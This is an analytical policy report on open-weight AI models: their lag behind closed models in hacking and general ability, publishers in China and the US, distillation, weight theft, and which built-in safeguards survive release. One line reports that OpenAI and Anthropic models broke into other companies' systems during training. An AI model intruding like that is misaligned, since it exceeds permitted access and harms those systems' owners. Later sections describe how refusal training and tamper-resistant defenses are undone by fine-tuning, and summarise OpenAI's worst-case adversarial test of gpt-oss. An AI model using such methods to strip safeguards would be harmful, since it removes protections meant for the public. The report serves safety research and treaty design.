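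| Network attempt using 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |

At these prices, about 45 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed. A low price can partly make up for a lag, because an attacker who fails most of the time can afford to try again. Repeated attempts work better in AISI's simulations than they would against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

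AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the result to other abilities. None of these figures measures the lag in biology, for example.

In October, Epoch AI published a separate estimate based on an index of hacking benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This gap is near the top of AISI's range, although GLM-5.3 was newer and stronger than the models AISI had tested.

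### Sudden jumps

An average lag is less useful when progress is uneven, as it was in April 2026, at least in hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest improvements AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI had measured open-weight models catching up steadily, but it cautioned that this trend did not predict whether they would repeat those jumps.

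Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, was 95 days behind closed models on the general index that Raschka used. In a joint hacking test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well short of the leading closed models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

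Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The best of those succeeded six or seven times in ten.

The private security company Irregular saw a similar pattern on a different set of simulated attacks. At the end of 2025, every model with public results had scored zero on it. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 has since succeeded too, though the best closed models remained more reliable over long operations. The lag between first successes can therefore be short even when the gap in reliability is large.

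GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it too could build complete exploits without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos Preview set. Their agreement makes the claim more credible because Anthropic, which sells closed models, was warning about the spread of these abilities, while Lambert thought others had exaggerated the danger. Neither statement is a precise measurement.

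The benchmark figures are roughly consistent with GLM-5.3 catching up to Mythos Preview. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 browser flaws and gives partial credit for weaker exploits. Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI and Z.ai may have used different settings, so the three-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

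Anthropic had meanwhile built Mythos 5, which scored 78% on the same benchmark. In a six-hour test of building attacks, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks, against 130 for GLM-5.3. On a third benchmark, for detecting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher, with 84.5% to 83.8%. GLM-5.3 could therefore appear to have no lag, a moderate one or a large one, depending on which part of an attack the benchmark covered.

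Open-weight developers therefore matched most of this jump in about five months, which is within the usual range. One case doesn't prove that they will match the next jump as quickly, but it is evidence against the idea that a sudden advance by a closed laboratory will stay out of public reach for years.

### The dispute over whether the gap is narrowing

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, make the clearest case that the gap is shrinking. They argue that no single benchmark can cover the whole history, because each one becomes too easy and developers lose interest in it. They therefore divide the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks: early growth from 2022, step-by-step reasoning from September 2024, and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer from late 2025. A closed laboratory opens each era with a new kind of model, and others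 then work out how to copy it. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each era, and concluded that this time halves from one era to the next.

In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with closed ones, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to a new version of DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the era of agents, they took 4.8 months if the count starts with Claude Opus 4.5, or six months if it starts with GPT-5.2. Starting with GPT-5.2 gives a reduction of about 30%, well short of half. Three eras also provide only two comparisons, and the researchers chose the boundaries and benchmarks after seeing how events turned out.

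Another benchmark, WeirdML, gives the opposite result for the reasoning era. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and has results going back to GPT-4 in 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of those results, concluded that no open-weight model had caught up with o1 after 11 months, and that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was still behind. Both analyses start with the same closed models and look at the same open-weight one, but they reach different conclusions about whether it had caught up because they used different problems.

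Whether the lag appears to be shrinking or growing also depends on the starting date. In the forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released the first version of R1, and had grown since then on both public and private tests. A comparison that starts in 2023 can still show a narrowing.

The table sets the main comparisons over time side by side.

| Measurement | Earlier lag | Later lag |
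|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, average | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (models of January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (June 2026) |
| CAISI, general ability of leading Chinese models | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues, first closed model of the era | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8–6 months (agents) |
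| Raschka, general index, on release day | 71 days (Llama 3.1, July 2024) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |

AISI's result is fairly good evidence that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, since the same institute ran both sets of tests. The general measurements show no consistent trend. Raschka's release-day figures rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The dates of CAISI's two figures are only two months apart, so the improvement between them could simply reflect when Z.ai released a strong model.

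A shorter lag also does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. Cloutier and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI released a new model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 213 days for closed laboratories in the first era. At those rates, a six-month lag has grown from less than one release to three or four.

The newest closed models may have widened the gap again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Claude Fable 5.1 stood at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the same publication). If Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Fable 5.1 on this index, as it does on the one Raschka used, it is about 8 points behind Fable 5.2. That would match the gap in the spring, although a shift in the scale could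 hide a change.

### Models that laboratories have not released

Nearly all of these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes available to customers, although the capability existed earlier inside the laboratory. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

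Those delays are as long as many of the lags between open and closed models. Amazon Ergo was released 175 days after Fable 5, but if Fable 5's abilities date from mid-February, Ergo was about 289 days behind the first model to have them. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, because leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models and its index includes only models with enough public results.

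Delays before release do not necessarily mean that closed laboratories are extending their lead. These laboratories have long held models back for testing, and Cloutier and colleagues argue that this cannot explain why catch-up times have fallen. Open-weight developers also finish their models before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI, for instance, offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27.

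The right starting point for measuring the lag depends on who is asking. A company that defends its networks with the best model on the market needs to know the lag from public release, when its head start begins. A government that wants to know how long a capability will exist before anyone can download it should count from the end of training. It has only scattered estimates of when laboratories finished particular models.

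## Who publishes model weights and how capabilities spread without publication

A few companies, most of them Chinese, produce the strongest open-weight models. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, counted four Chinese models among the top five in August. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among the most capable.

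All four companies operate under a government that could forbid their next release. No government can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### The publishers and their training runs

The leading publishers can change within a year. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that people discussing open-weight models used to mean Meta's Llamas almost always, but in the year to February 2026 they meant only Chinese models. In April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as a service, though it has also published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device. OpenAI, Google and Amazon publish some weights but keep their best models closed. Alibaba also keeps Qwen3-Max closed, a larger model than the Qwen3 model in the table below.

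Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several open-weight models released between July 2025 and January 2026. The table lists them with three closed models and gives each model's Capabilities Index score.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Yes | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Yes | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
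| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | Yes | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | Yes | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Yes | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | No | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | No | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |

Epoch AI labels its entries for the three closed models speculative, so only large differences mean much. One such difference is that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored about the same.

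These estimates follow roughly from a standard approximation:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (individual weights) that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, so the estimate in the table implies about 36 trillion tokens. A model's total size is therefore a poor guide to its training compute. According to the risk consultancy AKE Group's *China: AI's open weights and closed doors* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but that figure alone does not reveal how large the training run was.

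Training each of the five open-weight models in the table took four to six times the 10²⁴ operations that the Scher draft would allow. A looser treaty might not have covered them. All five fall below 10²⁵ operations, the highest threshold in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, and far below the 10²⁶ at which the 2023 US order required a report.

Runs of this size don't need a giant data center. Under the Scher draft's optimistic assumptions, 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations in about two months, and its drafters are unsure whether inspectors could find a site that small. The figure leaves out failed runs and the experiments before the final run, so a new developer would need considerably more computation. Even so, a company in a third country could plausibly replace today's publishers if the United States and China both stopped them from releasing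 weights.

Existing copies are a separate problem. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A government could order such a site to take a model down. That would stop casual users, but people who already had the files could keep and share them.

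### Why companies give their models away

Training a model is expensive, and BOFIT describes the commercial plan behind publishing one as a bid for market share. Other firms build products on the free model, and some then buy cloud services or technical support from its developer.

Chinese start-ups have a further reason to publish weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they have too few chips to serve many customers while also training the next model. If they publish the weights, customers can supply the hardware. A successful release also attracts investors and staff, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025.

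The Chinese state also gains. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes openness as a way to compensate for scarce hardware, since developers around the world improve the published models at no cost to China. Luong similarly argues that wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Webster adds that cheap Chinese models undercut American companies' high prices, which may appeal to leaders who resent US controls on chips.

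American chip controls probably strengthen one motive for publishing weights. A treaty that limited chips further without restricting publication could have the same effect on any developer still allowed to train models.

These motives could also fade. A company with enough chips and loyal customers has less reason to publish the weights of its best model, and Alibaba's handling of Qwen3-Max suggests that some publishers already think this way.

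### What Beijing allows

Webster is certain that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. On this view, officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they let companies release all three.

President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a commitment to open-weight models. Webster disagrees, because the same speech called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates from a 2017 Chinese plan, before today's language models existed.

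A few days before the speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. American models such as Claude Mythos had increased their concern.

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, and invited comments until November 15. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the strongest general-purpose models as one of the targets. Until the final catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the recipient, the destination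 and the intended use.

A ministry spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use some of these technologies to endanger both China and humanity as a whole, according to Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The draft bans exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restricts exports of AI technology for finding software flaws.

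The draft nevertheless treats open release generously. According to Xie and Huang, a company that open-sources a restricted AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, which the ministry describes as allowing export almost as soon as the company reports it. The ministry excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through a developer's online service, which is milder than the July talks had suggested.

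It is less clear how officials would treat a general-purpose model with dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Such a model could arguably fall under the restricted category for finding flaws, or even the ban on malicious code. The same weights can also be used to write ordinary software, and Z.ai cannot publish one ability without the other.

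DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were the first companies publicly reported to have gone through the new procedure. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported this as state approval, citing a social media account tied to the state broadcaster. Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) described it as completing a registration, which fits the ministry's text better. MiniMax's registration covers both open release and licensing abroad for some of its recent and forthcoming models. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the registration rule was in force.

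The registration system matters more for a treaty than its present leniency, because China now has a procedure through which companies tell the government about a release before it happens. Officials grant licenses automatically, but they could stop doing so, and a treaty could require them to refuse licenses for models above some level of ability.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing stricter, because the authorities already watch domestic internet use closely. Attacks on Chinese networks with a Chinese open-weight model seem more likely to do so.

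### What Washington allows

The US government has mostly encouraged open release. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes American open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to publish. An export rule from the previous administration would have required licenses to send the weights of the largest closed models abroad, but it exempted published weights. The present administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

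President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On August 4 the White House showed companies its testing framework, which it does not intend to publish. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relies on American press reports, the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities but not American open-weight ones. Companies submit their models voluntarily. Officials could extend the tests to open-weight models later if those models became much stronger.

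The exemption makes some sense today, because the best American open-weight models are well behind the closed ones. But open-weight models most need testing before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

Other signals from Washington are mixed. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) reports that 25 technology companies published a letter in July arguing that American leadership depends on open models. Officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models at the time. AKE Group reports that the release of Kimi K3 reopened a debate over whether open-weight models should face controls like those on advanced chips.

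By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed foreign organizations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response, including bans on government purchases and support for American alternatives. These measures affect which models Americans use, but they would not stop Moonshot AI from publishing its next model or a criminal in another country from downloading it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at certain points.

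Neither government has made a binding commitment to the other on any of this. Either could restrict its own publishers, but if it acted alone, it would lose influence and customers to the other country's companies. A treaty that restricted publishers in both countries could remove that disadvantage, provided no third country's publishers took their place.

### Distillation from closed models

A closed model's abilities can also spread through its answers. In distillation, a developer collects many outputs from a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate them, without needing the stronger model's weights. Laboratories often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distill their models in violation of their terms of use.

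In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month. According to Zhou, Anthropic again reported industrial-scale attempts in October and introduced new technical barriers. The accusations come from companies that compete with the developers they name and would benefit from restrictions on them.

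People disagree about how much of the catch-up is due to distillation. Lambert, an advocate of open models, thinks a large part probably is, because the best open-weight developers constantly learn from the strongest commercial models. But Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as training changes. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is graded on the results, so it depends more on its own practice than on another model's answers.

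Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million reported exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the data that Qwen3-235B apparently trained on. Distillation on this scale could not replace the main stage of training, but it could matter a great deal in the later stages, where developers use much less data to teach a model how to reason or carry out tasks.

Timing also limits how much distillation can contribute. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared 64 days after the closed model it matched, which left its developer little time to learn from that model. The developer could have learned from older models, but had to find the remaining improvement elsewhere. Anthropic's new barriers may eventually provide better evidence. If distillation explains most of the catch-up, effective barriers should make the lag grow, but developers had probably done much of the training for models released in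 late 2026 before October.

Distillation would be hard to catch with the training limits in the Scher draft. By the approximation above, training a model with 22 billion active parameters on 32 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than half of the 10²² operations that anyone could use without a report or approval. The recipient would still need a capable model to start from, but capable open-weight models are already available.

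The companies that sell closed models are better placed than chip inspectors to prevent distillation, because they can see unusual patterns in their customers' requests. A company could also keep a dangerous model off the market, since outsiders cannot distill a model they can't use. A treaty that halted frontier development but left the best models on sale would give other developers more time to distill them.

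### Leaks and theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, without training anything. If the thief publishes them, the effect is the same as an open release. If a government or a criminal group keeps them secret, fewer people gain the capability, but inspectors may never learn that it has spread.

Early leaks came from people who had legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024 after a customer's employee leaked it. Neither model was at the frontier, but both cases show that weights are harder to protect once a developer shares them with outside organizations.

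Leading laboratories guard their best models more closely, but they also face more capable attackers. AI itself adds to the danger. Xinhua notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models recently broke into other companies' systems during training.

A treaty that halted the frontier would lengthen the time for which companies had to keep their weights safe. Suppose *n* companies each hold a frontier model, and each has an independent chance *q* of losing it in any year. The probability of at least one theft in *T* years is

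*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nT*).

With four companies and a 5% annual chance for each, the probability of at least one theft is about 10% over six months and 64% over five years. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable estimate. At today's pace, an open-weight model matches a stolen one within months, so the theft then matters less. Under a halt, the stolen model could remain the most capable in existence for years. Better security would reduce *q*, and companies could reduce *n* by deleting weights they no longer used.

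A state that wants to prevent the theft of model weights has to regulate the security of companies that may never have broken a training limit. It also has to trust the other treaty members to do the same, because a group in any country can use weights stolen in another.

### Staff and ideas

A model's quality depends largely on knowledge of how to train it, and employees take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. They also share it informally; Lambert describes a Silicon Valley custom in which people from rival laboratories discuss their latest technical secrets with friends after work.

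Chinese laboratories share ideas more deliberately, and many build on methods others have published. Lambert thinks this helps new methods spread faster there than in the United States. Published weights also help methods spread by giving researchers a common model to experiment on. Researchers in both countries once used Llama for this, and their findings influenced later models. Qwen has since replaced Llama in this role.

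Governments can restrict know-how to some extent. The Chinese draft covers methods of training large models, according to Cailian Press, and the Scher draft would criminalize some lines of research. Either rule would be hard to enforce against people who share know-how in conversation, and neither could contain a method that researchers had already published.

Ideas spread more easily than weights but are less immediately useful. Someone who learns a better training method still has to get the chips and data to apply it, and a treaty can control the chips. But each improvement reduces the number of chips the next developer needs.

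## Which safeguards survive once weights are public

A company that keeps its model closed can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and ban customers. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. Only the safeguards built into the weights remain, and anyone with a copy can alter the weights. A treaty can require developers to build in safeguards, but the value of that rule depends on how long the safeguards last after release.

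### What each safeguard depends on

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) sorts safeguards by whether they operate in the model, in software around it, or in the developer's procedures. For a treaty, it is more useful to sort them by what they need to keep working.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | After publication |
|---|---|---|
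| Monitoring, customer checks, account bans | Requests passing through the developer's servers | Ends |
| Filters on requests and answers | Whoever runs the model leaving them on | Becomes optional |
| Corrections and withdrawal | The developer controlling every copy | Ends for existing copies |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Nobody retraining the model | Stays in the weights, but is easy to undo |
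| Training meant to resist tampering | Retraining being too slow or costly | Lasts somewhat longer |
| Removing dangerous material before training | Users being unable to supply what is missing | Lasts longest so far |

AISI concludes that once weights are public, developers permanently lose the safeguards that depend on controlling access. An earlier general framework relied on these safeguards, which were customer checks, limits on requests and answers, and oversight of where models run. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore shifts safeguards to the main stage of training and the wider ecosystem around the model.

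In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. A developer can always publish a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot make anyone switch.

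### Refusals and training against tampering

Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline certain requests, but it changes the model's behavior much more than its knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites the view that such training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. If so, a little further training can be enough to make them available again.

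The test results fit this explanation. AISI finds that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro barely hindered its hacking tests of those models. OpenAI's researchers produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused and was no worse than the original at general tasks.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a defense called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The defense quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A hospital that adapted a model to its own records could therefore pass on a less safe version without knowing it.

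Researchers have tried to build defenses that withstand deliberate retraining. The inventors often report that their defenses survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when outside researchers run the tests, the best defenses last only several hundred steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The outside tests deserve more trust, since inventors may test only the attacks they had in mind.

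According to *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026), another weakness of earlier defenses of this kind is that the developer must know in advance which topics to protect. The paper proposes a model that resists fine-tuning on any topic. That would also stop people from adapting the model to their own language or trade, which is a large part of why they want the weights. A publisher competing for market share would have little reason to adopt the method unless its rivals had to adopt it too.

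### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot easily provide facts it never learned, so some developers remove dangerous material from the training data. In the best-known experiment, O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford searched the data for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents passed this check. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest, while a milder version used a small AI model to review some of them and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

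The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. They measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer on this test scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version that never showed the model the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering had not reduced their general knowledge.

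The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the missing subject matter, over ten times as much as the defenses added after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more, and Casper and colleagues estimate that such an effort may cost only tens of dollars. Good training material could be a greater obstacle, since the harmless test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much material, and of what quality, a person would need to restore a dangerous ability.

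Even when filtering works, a model can still use information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both supplied the text and retrained the model. They add that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model, so the model's extra help may be small. That argument is more reassuring for simple facts than for problems that require someone to combine many sources.

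Filtering also seems to keep models from acquiring harmful knowledge, but not harmful tendencies. Models trained on data without abusive text do not reliably resist producing it, probably because insulting someone takes no specialist facts. Filtering may help least with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate what each needs. Hacking is also where the evidence of dangerous ability in open-weight models is strongest.

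### Newer results on filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To express how much medical ability a model had lost, they calculated

*S* = *C* / *C*′,

where *C* is the computing used to train the filtered model, and *C*′ is the computing with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, *S* was about 30 when they filtered documents and over 7,000 when they removed tokens. The second model was as poor at medicine as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored near chance on questions from two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology.

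The figure of 7,000 describes the model at release, before anyone tries to restore what it lacks. Rathi and Radford separately measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. The model with tokens removed from its training data needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, but the one with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had also filtered documents and found an advantage of more than tenfold. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and measures, so the tenfold figure, which Bengio and colleagues repeat, should not be taken as a general rule.

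The effect of scale is also mixed. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones in medicine, but they needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to catch up. All these models are small. By the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*, each of O'Brien's models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, about 1/250 as many as Kimi K2.5. Casper and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, so they might need more thorough filtering. They also note that models may infer dangerous facts from harmless ones.

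Results from a large model are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. But strict filtering would remove much more material, so the comparison doesn't show that it would fail at this scale. No developer has published a detailed test of strict filtering on a model near the frontier.

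Other researchers try to collect dangerous knowledge in one part of the model and cut that part out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during training, by letting dangerous examples change only certain weights and then setting those weights to zero. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries it on a model that has already learned the material, which is harder. Cutting out the chosen parts still left 30 to 37 points of the model's score on a biology test, which a further cleanup removed. A developer could use such a method to keep the full model for approved laboratories and publish the reduced one. A low score at release does not show that the knowledge would stay out after retraining, so the reduced model would have to pass the same retraining tests as a filtered one.

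*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". That is a fair reading of the evidence, though the other safeguards are weak. The paper also advises societies to prepare for misuse, because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

If users can change a model after release, testing only the released version is not enough. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out, before publishing gpt-oss-120b, how dangerous someone else could make it. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made private versions that no longer refused requests and trained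 some to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They left out the ability to improve AI itself, which they considered far from dangerous in this model.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

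| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Best overall, mostly by small margins |
| Biology, four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking competition problems | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed all of them without hints | Not compared |

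Extra training considerably improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing requests, but made little difference in hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions did not reach "High" capability in either field, and OpenAI released the model.

The study acknowledges most of its limits. It did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. Its training material was also small and incomplete, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Finally, its result is for a model from August 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits without human help.

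Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Test results also depend on the attacker the testers assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave this assumption unstated and proposes a standard way to describe it. Without such a standard, two treaty members could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it was safe to publish.

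OpenAI gave much weight to marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this alone. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises the best public score on a dangerous skill by no more than ε points. If the score starts at *R*₀, then after *n* releases it can reach

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ + *n*ε.

With a limit of three points per release, ten permitted releases could add 30 points. A treaty meant to deny a fixed capability would therefore also need a fixed ceiling, and would have to apply it to what the model could do after an attacker modified it.

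### Duties that stop at the first holder

A treaty can oblige a state to make its developers build safeguards into their models, but that duty binds the company that first holds the weights, not the people who download them later. A later holder may be a student or a criminal in another country, with no contract or license from any government. Developers attach terms of use, but these are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the license forbade it. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be responsible for harm from a model that someone other than its developer has modified.

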